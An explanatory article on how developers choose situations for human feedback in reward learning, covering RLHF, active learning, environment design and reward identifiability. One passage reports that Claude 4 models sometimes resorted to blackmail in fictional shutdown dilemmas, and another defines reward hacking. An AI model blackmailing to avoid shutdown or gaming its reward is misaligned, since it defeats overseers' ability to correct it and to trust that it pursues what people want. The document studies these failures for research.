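# Choosing the Situations in Which to Ask Humans How an AI Should Behave

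## Why the choice of situation matters

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down exactly how a system should behave, so they ask people to compare two responses, demonstrate a task or rate an outcome. A training procedure then turns the answers into a rule for the system's behavior. Each answer concerns a particular situation, such as a road layout, a user's message or a stage in a long task. Nobody can ask about every situation, so a developer or an algorithm has to pick some, and the system acts in all the others on what it learned from those.

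Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate the difficulty with the trolley problem, a philosophers' thought experiment in which a train will hit the people on its current track unless someone diverts it onto another. Suppose a system has to learn from people when to divert. A consequentialist judges by outcomes and wants as few people harmed as possible. A deontologist judges acts by rules, and one such rule forbids steering the train into people it would otherwise miss. With some made-up head counts, the two compare like this:

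| On the current track | On the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | nobody | divert | divert |
| nobody | 3 people | stay | stay |
| 1 person | 4 people | stay | stay |
| 5 people | 1 person | divert | stay |

In the training environment that Reddy and colleagues imagine, only junctions like those in the top three rows are common. If we start with even odds between the two moral rules and ask a person about a thousand such junctions, the odds stay even, because both rules predict every answer equally well. If the person answers in line with their own values 95 percent of the time, a single question about the bottom row moves the odds to 19 to 1 in favor of the rule that matches the answer.

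If there are only two simple rules to choose between, a developer can ask people which one they hold. Reddy and colleagues doubt that asking people for their rule works in complex domains, where users may not foresee everything a system could do and so cannot state a rule that covers it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap of this kind in the training of Claude 4, a family of commercial language models from Anthropic. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas where they faced a shutdown. The paper attributes this mostly to the gap in coverage. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chats with a user, whereas in the dilemmas the models acted on their own with software tools. Adding tool definitions to the chat environments substantially reduced the misbehavior, even though the users' requests did not call for any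 tools.

The situations in which developers catch a system failing are not necessarily the right ones to train on. Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on such situations, and misbehavior fell on the test that those situations resembled, but not on separate automated audits.

### From feedback to behavior

People's answers usually shape a system's behavior through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Liu, Shi and Sun describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a language model first learns to imitate good responses that people have written. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. One prompt in their running example asks who the president of South Africa is. The annotator prefers one model's answer, Cyril Ramaphosa with a suggestion to check a recent source, over another model's answer, Jacob Zuma.

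These comparisons serve to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores behavior by how desirable it is. The estimate itself is the reward model. Its usual form assumes that the chance of a person preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ in situation $x$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If the scores differ by two, the higher-scoring response has about an 88 percent chance. Fitting the reward model adjusts its scores to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The last step trains the policy, the rule the system uses to choose its responses, to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for differing too much from the model that learned by imitation. Some newer methods skip the reward model and fit the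 policy directly to the comparisons, but they too learn only from the prompts in the comparison data.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out a mismatch between fitting a reward model to explain comparisons and then using it to train behavior. An error in a situation that no comparison covered doesn't worsen the fit, but it can do great damage during policy training, which reinforces high-scoring behavior even when the score is undeserved. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

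In practice, the fitting and training steps often alternate, and the policy's behavior in one round supplies the material for the next round of questions. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, most work uses this material as is. People then give their views on whatever situations the system encountered during training, which is also a choice of situations, but an unintentional one.

### Situations and queries

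A designer chooses both a situation, meaning the circumstances in which the AI acts, and a query. The query is what the person is asked to do in that situation, such as compare two responses or demonstrate an action.

A better query can get more information from the same situation. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats nearly all feedback as a choice from a set of options. Someone who compares two paths chooses between those two, someone who demonstrates a path implicitly chooses it over every other path they could have taken, and someone who switches a robot off chooses that over letting it continue. The probability of choosing option $c$ is proportional to $e^{\beta r(c)}$, where $r(c)$ is the option's reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross a small grid with a rug on it.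 Comparing two paths that both reach the goal gives information about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration on the same grid also rules out reward functions on which reaching the goal is bad, because the person reached it when they could have stopped short.

A query can reveal only so much in a given situation, though. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) study how to infer a reward function from demonstrations. Their maze contains three goal squares and some lava. An expert who wants to reach a goal quickly always walks to the nearest one, so even a thousand demonstrations in a fixed maze would not reveal the other two. When an algorithm rearranged the obstacles between rounds, two demonstrations in each of three mazes were enough to locate all three goals and the strips of lava. Randomly generated mazes did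 not achieve this. In some of them, the expert could not reach any goal, so the demonstration was uninformative.

The trolley case has the same structure. If the two reward functions agree at every common junction, comparisons, ratings and demonstrations at those junctions can't distinguish between them.

### Letting the algorithm pick the examples

In active learning, a machine learning algorithm selects the examples that people label. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes a simple program that sorts newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. The program got 73 percent right after people labeled 30 posts picked at random, and 81 percent when they instead labeled 30 posts it was least certain about.

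The most common form in applied work starts with a large collection of unlabeled cases that the developer already holds, called the candidate pool. A log of past user messages could serve as one. An algorithm ranks all the cases, and people label the ones at the top.

Sometimes cases arrive one at a time instead, and the algorithm decides whether to ask a person about each one as it arrives. Settles suggests this approach for devices with little memory or processing power. Another advantage is that every case is real.

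An algorithm can also invent cases, as ReQueST, the method of Reddy and colleagues, does to get its hypothetical behaviors. Of the three forms, only this one can reach a situation missing from every log, but the invented cases may be nonsense. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had people label handwritten characters that a learning program had generated. Many were unreadable hybrids of several characters. Invented cases worked much better where no person had to interpret them. A laboratory robot designed and ran its own yeast experiments at a hundredth of the cost of randomly generated ones.

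Settles also describes a region of uncertainty, the set of new cases on which two models can disagree even though they agree on every label so far. The five-against-one junction in the bottom row of the trolley table is special because it lies in this region, while the common junctions lie outside it.

None of this guarantees that clever selection beats luck. Kaufmann and colleagues report that selection by uncertainty often does better than random selection in RLHF experiments, but that in some well-known ones random selection held its own. They regard it as an open question which selection rule suits which domain. (A selection rule is the formula or procedure that ranks the candidates.)

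### When the situation is itself up for choice

Ordinary active learning selects which cases to label from an existing set. Kaufmann and colleagues note that in RLHF, the learning system also influences which cases exist, because its own behavior produces them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues draw a related contrast with earlier work on demonstrations, in which researchers asked the expert what to do in particular states of a fixed environment, mostly to reduce uncertainty about the expert's actions there. Changing the environment puts the expert in the same state under different conditions, such as at the same corner of the maze with the short path blocked. Two reward functions may make the same move best when the path is open but different moves best when it is blocked.

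*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) applies the idea to comparisons. Its method, CRED, designs both new environments and the pairs of paths that people compare in them. In grid worlds and in navigation on street maps, CRED needed fewer rounds than earlier methods to learn the reward function, and the learned function worked better in environments not used in training. The drawback is computing time, because CRED has to train a policy for each reward function it considers.

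Choosing which situations to ask about matters most when the system will work somewhere unlike the place it trained. In a navigation task that Reddy and colleagues built, the system trained from one corner of a map and then had to start from the opposite corner, near a trap. Two comparison methods asked only about positions that the system reached in training, which almost never included the trap. The reward model therefore had no label for the trap, and the finished systems failed 75 percent of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to expose this weakness, and the "users" were programs that answered from a known reward function, so the figure is not an estimate of failure rates in real products. The result does show that asking more questions about positions near the training corner would not fix the problem.

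### The aim, and why nobody can compute it

The standard for judging a choice of situations is regret, the value lost by acting on the current estimate instead of on the true reward function. Let $V^{*}_r(x)$ be the most value that any policy could achieve in situation $x$ if the true reward function is $r$, and $V^{\pi}_r(x)$ the value that policy $\pi$ achieves there. The regret is the difference. Now let a developer who can afford $B$ human answers choose a set of situations $S$, with one answer in each to keep things simple. The answers form a dataset $D$, and training on $D$ yields a policy $\pi_D$. The developer wants to solve

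$$\min_{|S| \le B} \; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p} \; \mathbb{E}_{D \mid S, r} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho} \left[ V^{*}_r(x) - V^{\pi_D}_r(x) \right]$$

This expression first averages the regret in each situation over the situations the system will meet in deployment, where $\rho$ gives their frequencies. It then averages over the answers people might give, and over the reward functions that might be true, weighted by the developer's current belief $p$. In *CRED* (2026), a later paper on the method of that name, the belief is about the weights a person gives to features of a path. Each comparison updates this belief, and the questions stop after a fixed number of rounds.

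The trolley case shows how the formula values human answers. Suppose one junction in a thousand is a five-against-one dilemma, a wrong choice there loses one unit of value, and the system already handles the common junctions correctly. At even odds between the two moral rules, either choice in the dilemma has a one-half chance of being wrong, so the expected regret is 0.0005 per junction. A thousand more answers about common junctions would not change that, but one answer about the dilemma that is 95 percent reliable would cut it to 0.00005. If the dilemma never came up in deployment, that answer would have no value, however uncertain the system was about the dilemma. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the same criticism of selection rules that target uncertainty alone, because these rules use human answers on states that no good policy would visit.

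The formula requires things that developers do not have. One is $\rho$. Ideally, a question would be measured by how much it would improve the deployed system's performance, but Reddy and colleagues abandon this measure because they do not assume that anyone knows the deployment environment in advance. Developers also lack the true reward function, which the questions are meant to find out. They can average over a belief about it instead, but this works only if the belief assigns some probability to the true function.

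Even with both, the computation would be infeasible. To choose just the next situation for a demonstration, the algorithm in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has to consider, for each candidate situation, every reward function that might be true and every demonstration an expert might then give. For each combination, it has to update its belief, find the best policy under the new belief and calculate that policy's regret. With a thousand candidate situations, a hundred reward functions and a hundred demonstrations for each function, picking one question takes ten million rounds of updating and policy search. Choosing a whole set at once would take far more computation, as there are about $10^{85}$ ways to pick 50 situations from a thousand. Most methods therefore choose one question at a time, or a batch with little coordination between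 the questions.

Every practical method optimizes a substitute for regret and relies on regret falling along with it. A popular method picks situations in which several separately trained reward models disagree, but it ignores how often a situation will occur and how much is at stake in it. Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the unknown deployment frequencies with a worst case, choosing the environment in which even the best policy under current beliefs would have the highest expected regret. This accounts for the stakes, but may use up questions on environments that rarely arise.

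The formula also assumes a single true $r$. But annotators differ in their values as well as in their care and expertise, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether a reward model should represent the average person, a subgroup, each individual or some robust compromise.

A developer naturally starts with the answers already collected and the reward functions still consistent with them. The developer then gathers candidate situations and uses a selection rule to rank them by how much they would learn from an answer. A more targeted search looks for edge cases, where the current reward function or policy gives the wrong behavior although it works in ordinary situations. Language models complicate these steps because their situations are prompts, and people can write prompts about anything. Contested cases, in which reasonable people disagree or two accepted principles conflict, also complicate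 them. Before a situation goes to annotators, someone has to check that people can judge it. After collecting the answers, the developer tests the system on held-out situations, which were not used to collect feedback, to see whether what it learned carries over.

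## What answers from one situation leave undecided

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door by a 10-minute paved path or a 6-minute path across grass, and its owner prefers the paved path. If the owner cares only about delay and grass, they must consider crossing the grass worse than a 4-minute delay, but their answer doesn't show whether it is as bad as a 5-minute delay or a 500-minute one. The answer also doesn't show how long a detour the robot should take to avoid waking someone asleep on a bench. Repeating the question wouldn't help, because neither path has a sleeping person on it.

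Let $g$ be the cost of crossing the grass and $w$ the cost of waking someone, both in minutes of delay. Each answer then becomes an inequality:

| Choice | Owner's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes on paving, or 6 across grass | paving | $g > 4$ |
| 20 minutes on paving, or 6 across grass | grass | $g < 14$ |
| 15 minutes on paving, or 6 across grass | paving | $g > 9$ |
| 10 minutes on paving, or 6 on paving past a sleeper | the 10-minute path | $w > 4$ |

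A developer can keep narrowing the range of possible values for $g$ by varying the length of the paved path, for as long as the owner is willing to answer. But every value of $w$ fits the answers equally well until a situation includes a sleeper.

The true reward function is identifiable if the available feedback could, in principle, single it out, but often it could not. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions may fit the feedback equally well, even with unlimited data. How much this matters depends on what the system will do.

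### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

The problem has a long history in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ambiguity that a developer can ignore from the ambiguity that can cause mistakes. It calls two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if they make the same behavior optimal in every possible environment. An environment here is a set of states, the actions available in them, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. For example, if four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 leaves the optimal behavior unchanged in every environment, so a developer can ignore the difference.

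Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. One example is a reward function that gives every state the same reward. Any behavior is optimal under it, so no observation can rule it out. They therefore assume that the agent cares about something.

Experimental unidentifiability is the harmful kind. It occurs when two reward functions would lead to different behavior in some environments, but not in those the learner has observed. The value of $w$ is unidentifiable in this way, and so is the choice between the two moral rules at the common trolley junctions.

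To work out which reward functions remain possible, Amin and Singh start from an older result by Ng and Russell. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a list of state rewards $R$ exactly when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The matrix $P_a$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ holds them under the observed policy. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the long-run value of each state for an agent that keeps following $\pi$. The inequality therefore requires that no other action would lead, on average, to states with higher long-run value.

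If the environment and the policy are known, $R$ is the only unknown, so each observed policy gives a set of linear inequalities on the rewards, similar to those in the robot's table. The reward functions that satisfy all of them form a region with flat sides. A policy from another environment adds inequalities and may shrink the region.

In one maze, an agent takes a shortest route to a square $x$ from wherever it starts. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps a square $y$ is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest route to $x$ allows. Both explanations fit the agent's complete policy in that maze. Moving the walls helps to tell them apart, as it did in the maze that Kleine Buening and colleagues used. The agent's behavior in a second maze shows that $y$ has some value. In a third, the agent heads for $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and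 $y$ at most 4, which gives an idea of how the two rewards compare.

### How few environments it takes

Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can build any environment on a fixed set of states can remove all the experimental ambiguity, to any desired precision, with surprisingly few environments. Their procedure begins with a knockout tournament to find the best state. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the partner state, which shows which state it prefers. Each round eliminates half the candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

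The procedure then estimates the value of every other state relative to these two. The agent can stay in the state or take a gamble that puts it permanently in either the worst state, with probability $\alpha$, or the best state. If it takes the gamble, the state is worth no more than the gamble's average. Each adjustment of $\alpha$ halves the remaining range of possible values, just as the 15-minute path halved the range for $g$.

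The number of environments grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error on a scale from 0 (worst state) to 1 (best). For an error of at most 0.01, this means about 20 environments for 100 states and under 50 for a million.

These figures are numbers of environments, not of human answers. The learner receives a full policy for each environment, with one choice for every state, so twenty environments with 100 states each come to about 2,000 choices.

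The result also assumes that the agent always acts optimally, that the learner sees what the agent would do even in states it never reaches, and that the learner can impose any dynamics. Amin and Singh call the last assumption unrealistic. The robot's owner can easily compare two paths, but it is much less clear how the owner would judge a choice between staying on a lawn forever and a 30 percent chance of something worse.

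They therefore also consider a learner who has to choose from a limited set of environments, where even trying them all may leave some ambiguity. In their simulations, the learner could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After one maze, the best estimate was still wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes, the largest error was about 0.27 when an algorithm picked each maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, and 0.97 with the better of two ways of picking at random. Random mazes were enough to remove most of the error here, and careful selection removed much of the rest.

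### Tasks that arrive on their own

Most systems can't design the environments they act in. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) compare a learner that chooses its tasks with one that can't. They split the reward into a known part that is specific to the task and an unknown part that the person brings to every task. For a self-driving car, the known part might reward parallel parking, while the unknown part covers courtesy to other drivers. A car that optimized only the known part might park accurately but block in the cars next to it.

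If the learner chooses the tasks, it can add a known bonus or penalty to each state and see whether the person still prefers that state to a fixed reference state. This is again a search by halving. The number of demonstrations it needs is proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ and does not depend on the number of states, because each demonstration covers all the states at once.

When tasks arrive on their own, the system acts first and the person steps in with a demonstration only if the system's policy falls short by more than $\epsilon$. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every reward function still possible, and acts on the one at its center. Each mistake rules out about half of the ellipsoid. The algorithm then fits a new ellipsoid around what is left, and the loose fit gives back much of the gain. This leads to a limit of

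$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes in total, where $d$ is now the number of unknown reward values. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 100 mistakes for three unknowns and about 121,000 for a hundred. That is a worst case, but no algorithm can do away with the dependence on $d$. Amin and colleagues show that an adversary who picks the tasks can force a number of mistakes proportional to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, by asking about one unknown at a time.

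If the person demonstrates single runs instead of a complete policy, the guarantee gets much weaker, growing with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

A limit on the number of mistakes also doesn't ensure that the robot learns what the person wants. If the robot meets no sleepers for a year, it makes no mistakes about them and learns nothing about $w$. When it does meet one, it may still wake them without exceeding the limit. So waiting for tasks to arrive can be a reasonable policy when mistakes are minor and easy to correct, but a developer would want to ask beforehand when they are serious.

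### When two environments are enough

The results so far assume an agent that never errs. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) instead assumes that people choose somewhat at random, with better actions more likely. With 100 states and four actions in each, the reward function has 400 unknown values. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves 100 values undetermined, one per state.

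Cao and colleagues describe exactly what is free. For any function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the reward function

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces the observed policy $\pi$. Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\lambda$ measures how random the person's choices are. An action may be attractive because it is rewarding now or because it leads somewhere good, and behavior in one environment can't separate the two. Better statistics won't fix this, since it is, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) puts it, "not a quirk of any particular estimator".

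A second environment can fix it by changing where the actions lead while the immediate rewards stay the same. Watching someone more or less patient, with a different $\gamma$, can also work. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. For $n$ states and $k$ actions, two environments determine the reward function up to an added constant if and only if

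$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

There are $2n$ unknowns, one value per state in each environment, and the harmless constant accounts for the missing one. The test is not hard to pass. All 100 randomly generated cases that Rolland and colleagues tried passed it, as did two copies of a 10-by-10 grid that differed only in how often a move went astray (40 percent of the time in one and 20 percent in the other).

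Two environments suffice here, while Amin and Singh need a number that grows with the size of the problem, because the agent here is assumed to err at a known rate. An agent that never errs shows only which action is better. Errors at a known rate also show by how much, since people confuse options of similar value more often than options of very different value. This extra information depends on knowing the exact choice probabilities, and nobody knows them.

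*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses a two-state example to show how badly this can go wrong. The expert prefers one of the states, and its actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. The pair of environments passes the rank test because the effect in the second is not exactly zero. But an expert whose actions barely matter behaves almost the same whatever it wants, so the exact opposite of the true reward function fits its behavior nearly perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward falls short by about 4.8, on a scale where collecting the reward at every step would be worth 10.

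So the environments have to differ enough, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much they differ. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly the expert's behavior would respond to a small change in each aspect of the reward, which is more directly useful. If the behavior would not respond at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment will help identify that aspect, and if the response is weak, many may be needed. Choosing environments on this basis produced equally transferable reward functions with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested.

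Some preferences stay undecided no matter how many environments the learner tries. Rolland and colleagues prove this for preferences about any variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather. A person may love sunshine, but their choices need not show this if nothing they do affects the weather. The system may not need to resolve such ambiguity to act well. In a grid where wind pushed the agent, four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for other wind patterns, even though the reward function remained ambiguous. This gives developers an easier target than full identification, because the feedback has to settle only the differences that could change what the system does where it will work.

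### Finding the gap from features

Listing a reward for every state is impractical in a large environment, so most methods describe outcomes by a few features and learn a weight for each. The robot's features are minutes, grass crossings and sleepers woken. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses such features to prove when feedback from a single environment must leave part of the reward undecided.

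The difference between two paths is the features of one minus the features of the other. For example, the 10-minute paved path minus the 6-minute grass path gives $(4, -1, 0)$. The span of an environment's differences is the set of everything one can get by scaling and adding them. If a second environment has two paths whose difference is outside the first environment's span, then some wrong reward function agrees with all the feedback the first environment could produce but conflicts with feedback from the second.

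We can construct the wrong function by following the proof. Suppose the robot's true weights are $(-1, -10, -8)$, so crossing grass is as bad as 10 extra minutes of travel and waking someone is as bad as 8. In a garden without sleepers, every difference has a zero in third place, so changing the third weight from $-8$ to $-3$ affects no comparison. On a street, the robot can take 10 minutes on a quiet path or 6 minutes past a sleeper. The difference, quiet path minus the other, is $(4, 0, -1)$. With the true weights, its score is $-4 + 8 = 4$, which favors the quiet path. With the altered weights, its score is $-4 + 3 = -1$, so the robot takes the faster path and wakes the sleeper.

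Including a sleeper may not be enough. If somebody is always asleep on the grass and the robot can't cross without waking them, every difference has the same number in second and third place. The robot can then learn from the answers only that the combined penalty for grass and sleeper is 18 minutes. A robot that assigned all 18 minutes to the grass would fit the feedback perfectly but wouldn't avoid waking someone asleep on a pavement. For the robot to separate the two penalties, the owner has to see a situation where one occurs without the other.

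A developer can check existing feedback by writing down the feature difference behind each answer, computing the span of these differences, and looking for differences outside it that the system will face in deployment. The same check can show that a planned batch of questions is redundant before anyone spends time answering them.

A difference inside the span may still be unsettled. In the garden where the owner only chose between 10 minutes and 6, grass was in the span, yet $g$ could have been anything above 4. Larian and colleagues give a similar example with two grid layouts that share the same two features. Every reward function that fitted full feedback in the first layout also fitted it in the second, but some that fitted the second did not fit the first, so a teacher who could use only one layout should choose the first.

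The type of query also affects how much ambiguity remains. With five queries of each type in one of these layouts, demonstrations left the fewest possible reward functions, since each one counts as many comparisons. With unlimited queries, comparisons did best, because they can also rank two bad paths. But this advantage depends on comparing paths that differ in ways that matter. On maps with lava, randomly paired paths seldom differed in whether they touched it, so most comparisons were uninformative. Larian and colleagues built an algorithm, HSCOT, that picks environments and queries to cover as many different constraints as possible.

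### What the theory takes for granted

The span test can find gaps only among the features on the list. If the robot's designer never thought of sleepers, the list contains minutes and grass, the garden covers both, and the test finds nothing missing. Larian and colleagues assume that the right features are known in advance, as do Villin and colleagues.

Rolland and colleagues show how much this assumption matters with a model in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons it can't control. With two experts and no assumption about the form of the reward, the matrix in the rank test had a rank of 552, below the 799 required. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), the same two experts were enough to determine it exactly. The assumption was true in the simulation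 because the researchers had built it in. With real people, a short list of features will make the answers look more conclusive even if the list is wrong.

The person's mistakes cause a different problem. If the learner treats every answer as a strict inequality, one mistake can permanently eliminate the true reward function. Allowing for random errors avoids this, and it makes repeated questions more useful than the opening example suggested. Suppose the owner chooses the paved path 88 times out of 100. Under the comparison model used in RLHF, with one minute of delay as one unit of reward, the paved path is better by about two minutes, so $g$ is about 6. But if the owner's choices are noisier, so that a gap of four minutes produces the same 88 percent, $g$ is about 8. The estimate depends on the error rate, which can't be determined from the same answers. Under either assumption, the answers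 contain no information about $w$.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that their guarantees still hold when the expert is imperfect, but with an added error term. Villin and colleagues show that theirs weaken in proportion to how far the expert falls short. A small amount of human error therefore weakens these guarantees only to a limited extent. A consistent bias is worse, because more answers won't average it out.

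Every result that combines environments assumes that the person wants the same thing in all of them. Suppose the owner would accept a 10-minute detour to spare the grass after rain, but not even a 2-minute one in a dry summer. These answers imply both $g > 10$ and $g < 2$, and no reward function with a fixed cost for grass fits both. A learner that allows for errors will treat the disagreement as noise and settle on a cost in between, which is wrong in both seasons. A developer who checks for contradictions may notice that something is missing. But if all the questions had come from the rainy season, the answers would have agreed and the developer would have had no warning.

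One response is to ask people directly about the effect of the circumstances. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) discuss a kitchen robot that can ignore a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. They argue that the person's preference for safety is the same in both cases, and that heat only changes how much distance from the stove matters. They show people two scenes and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, the person can answer that the scenes are equal. The robot learns from these answers how heat changes the importance of distance, and can reuse that when learning other tasks.

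In simulations with a robot arm, this method needed a tenth as many preference queries as earlier methods to reach the same accuracy. In a study with 12 people, participants taught the robot their own preferences, which varied from person to person. Nobody has to specify in advance that heat matters, but the robot must measure the stove's temperature. Without that measurement, the robot can't distinguish a hot kitchen from a cold one, and people will seem to give opposite answers about the same situation.

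## Where candidate situations come from

Suppose the delivery robot's developer finds that the owner's answers don't settle how bad it is to wake someone. The developer now needs a situation that includes someone sleeping, but a selection rule can't supply one because it only ranks situations already in the candidate pool. If the pool is a year of delivery records from streets where nobody sleeps outdoors, even the top-ranked situation will be another choice between grass and paving.

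Developers can fill the pool with logs of real use, run a simulator with adjustable settings, ask experts to write cases, or have a language model generate them. Roughly, the four compare like this:

| Source | Coverage | Cost | Privacy | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | common situations, few rare ones | low, apart from cleaning | a serious concern | highest |
| Simulator | every combination of its settings, nothing else | high to build, then low | no concern | limited by the simulator |
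| Experts | serious cases that an expert thinks of | high per case | a concern if cases come from practice | usually good |
| Language model | broad, but skewed by the model's habits | low per case | little concern, unless it starts from real cases | often looks artificial |

Situations appear in logs about as often as users meet them, so logs are a poor source of rare situations. A log of 100,000 deliveries has only about a 10 percent chance of containing a situation that arises once in a million deliveries. Researchers may also lack access to logs. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses 25 of the first author's own coding sessions as real examples to compare with artificial ones. These sessions involved lower stakes than the typical artificial session.

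A simulator can produce a rare situation as easily as a common one. Amin and Singh's mazes are a simple example, in which the only setting is the position of the walls. A street simulator might let the developer set path lengths, weather and the number of pedestrians, and then step through every combination. But if it has no setting for people asleep on benches, they won't appear in any combination.

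Experts can think of cases too rare to appear in any usage log, and they know which details would change the answer. Language models can write hundreds of variations in the time an expert needs to write one, but someone still has to specify what to vary.

### Situations the system itself reaches

A pool that contains only the situations competent people get into will include few that follow a mistake. Good drivers rarely drift off the road, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to get back onto it. A system that learns from these recordings will eventually drift off the road, and it will have had no feedback on what to do there.

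Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much this can cost. Take a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. The expert, whose policy is $\pi^*$, labels only the states that the expert visits, and the learner ends up choosing the wrong action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of them. Then

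$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the extra loss can be as high as 10. This happens if all the errors fall on the first step. A 10 percent chance of a mistake there and no chance of one afterwards averages 0.001 per step, but if the learner never recovers, one time in ten it incurs the full loss on all 100 steps, an average of 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the task, the extra loss is about 5, and it still grows with the square of the task's length as long as the error rate is small.

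Now suppose that the expert labels the states the learner reaches, and that the learner gets its error rate down to 0.001 on those. The limit becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$, the extra cost is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. If even the expert can't recover, as when the car has gone off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as 100 and the limit is back at 10. Labeling the learner's own states therefore helps with mistakes that can be put right, and much less with irreversible ones.

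Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts by training a policy on the expert's own runs. It then runs that policy, asks the expert what they would have done in each state it reached, adds the answers to the data and trains a new policy on all the data. These rounds repeat until the data cover the states the learner is likely to reach. Early policies make mistakes that lead to states later policies avoid, so the expert can control some of the steps at first, although giving the policy full control after the first round often worked best. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, with labels from a human, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with labels from a planning program. Its guarantee is weak if no policy of the chosen type can match the expert on all the collected states, because $\epsilon$ then stays high however many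 labels the expert provides.

For similar reasons, it helps to collect feedback on a language model's own outputs. If people write ideal answers to a fixed list of questions, the model learns little about the bad answers it tends to give. Rating its actual answers covers those, and the developer can draw the questions from real conversations. The drawback is that people have to keep rating for as long as training continues, because the model's answers change as it trains. A new model also gives different answers, whereas developers can use one database of ideal answers to train many models.

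Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, tested the idea on simulated robots that learn from comparisons between short stretches of behavior. Training leaves behind a large store of past runs, and most earlier methods drew their questions from it at random. Many of these runs come from policies that the robot has since abandoned, and a better reward estimate for them does little to improve the current policy. For each stored run $\tau$, DUO therefore adds up the log probabilities that the current policy $\pi$ gives to the actions in it:

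$$O(\tau) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Runs with a below-average total drop out. The chance of drawing any other run is proportional to how many standard deviations its total is above the average. For example, if the average is −200 and the standard deviation is 20, a run at −160 is twice as likely to be drawn as one at −180, and a run at −210 is never drawn. An old run can stay in the pool if the current policy might still produce it.

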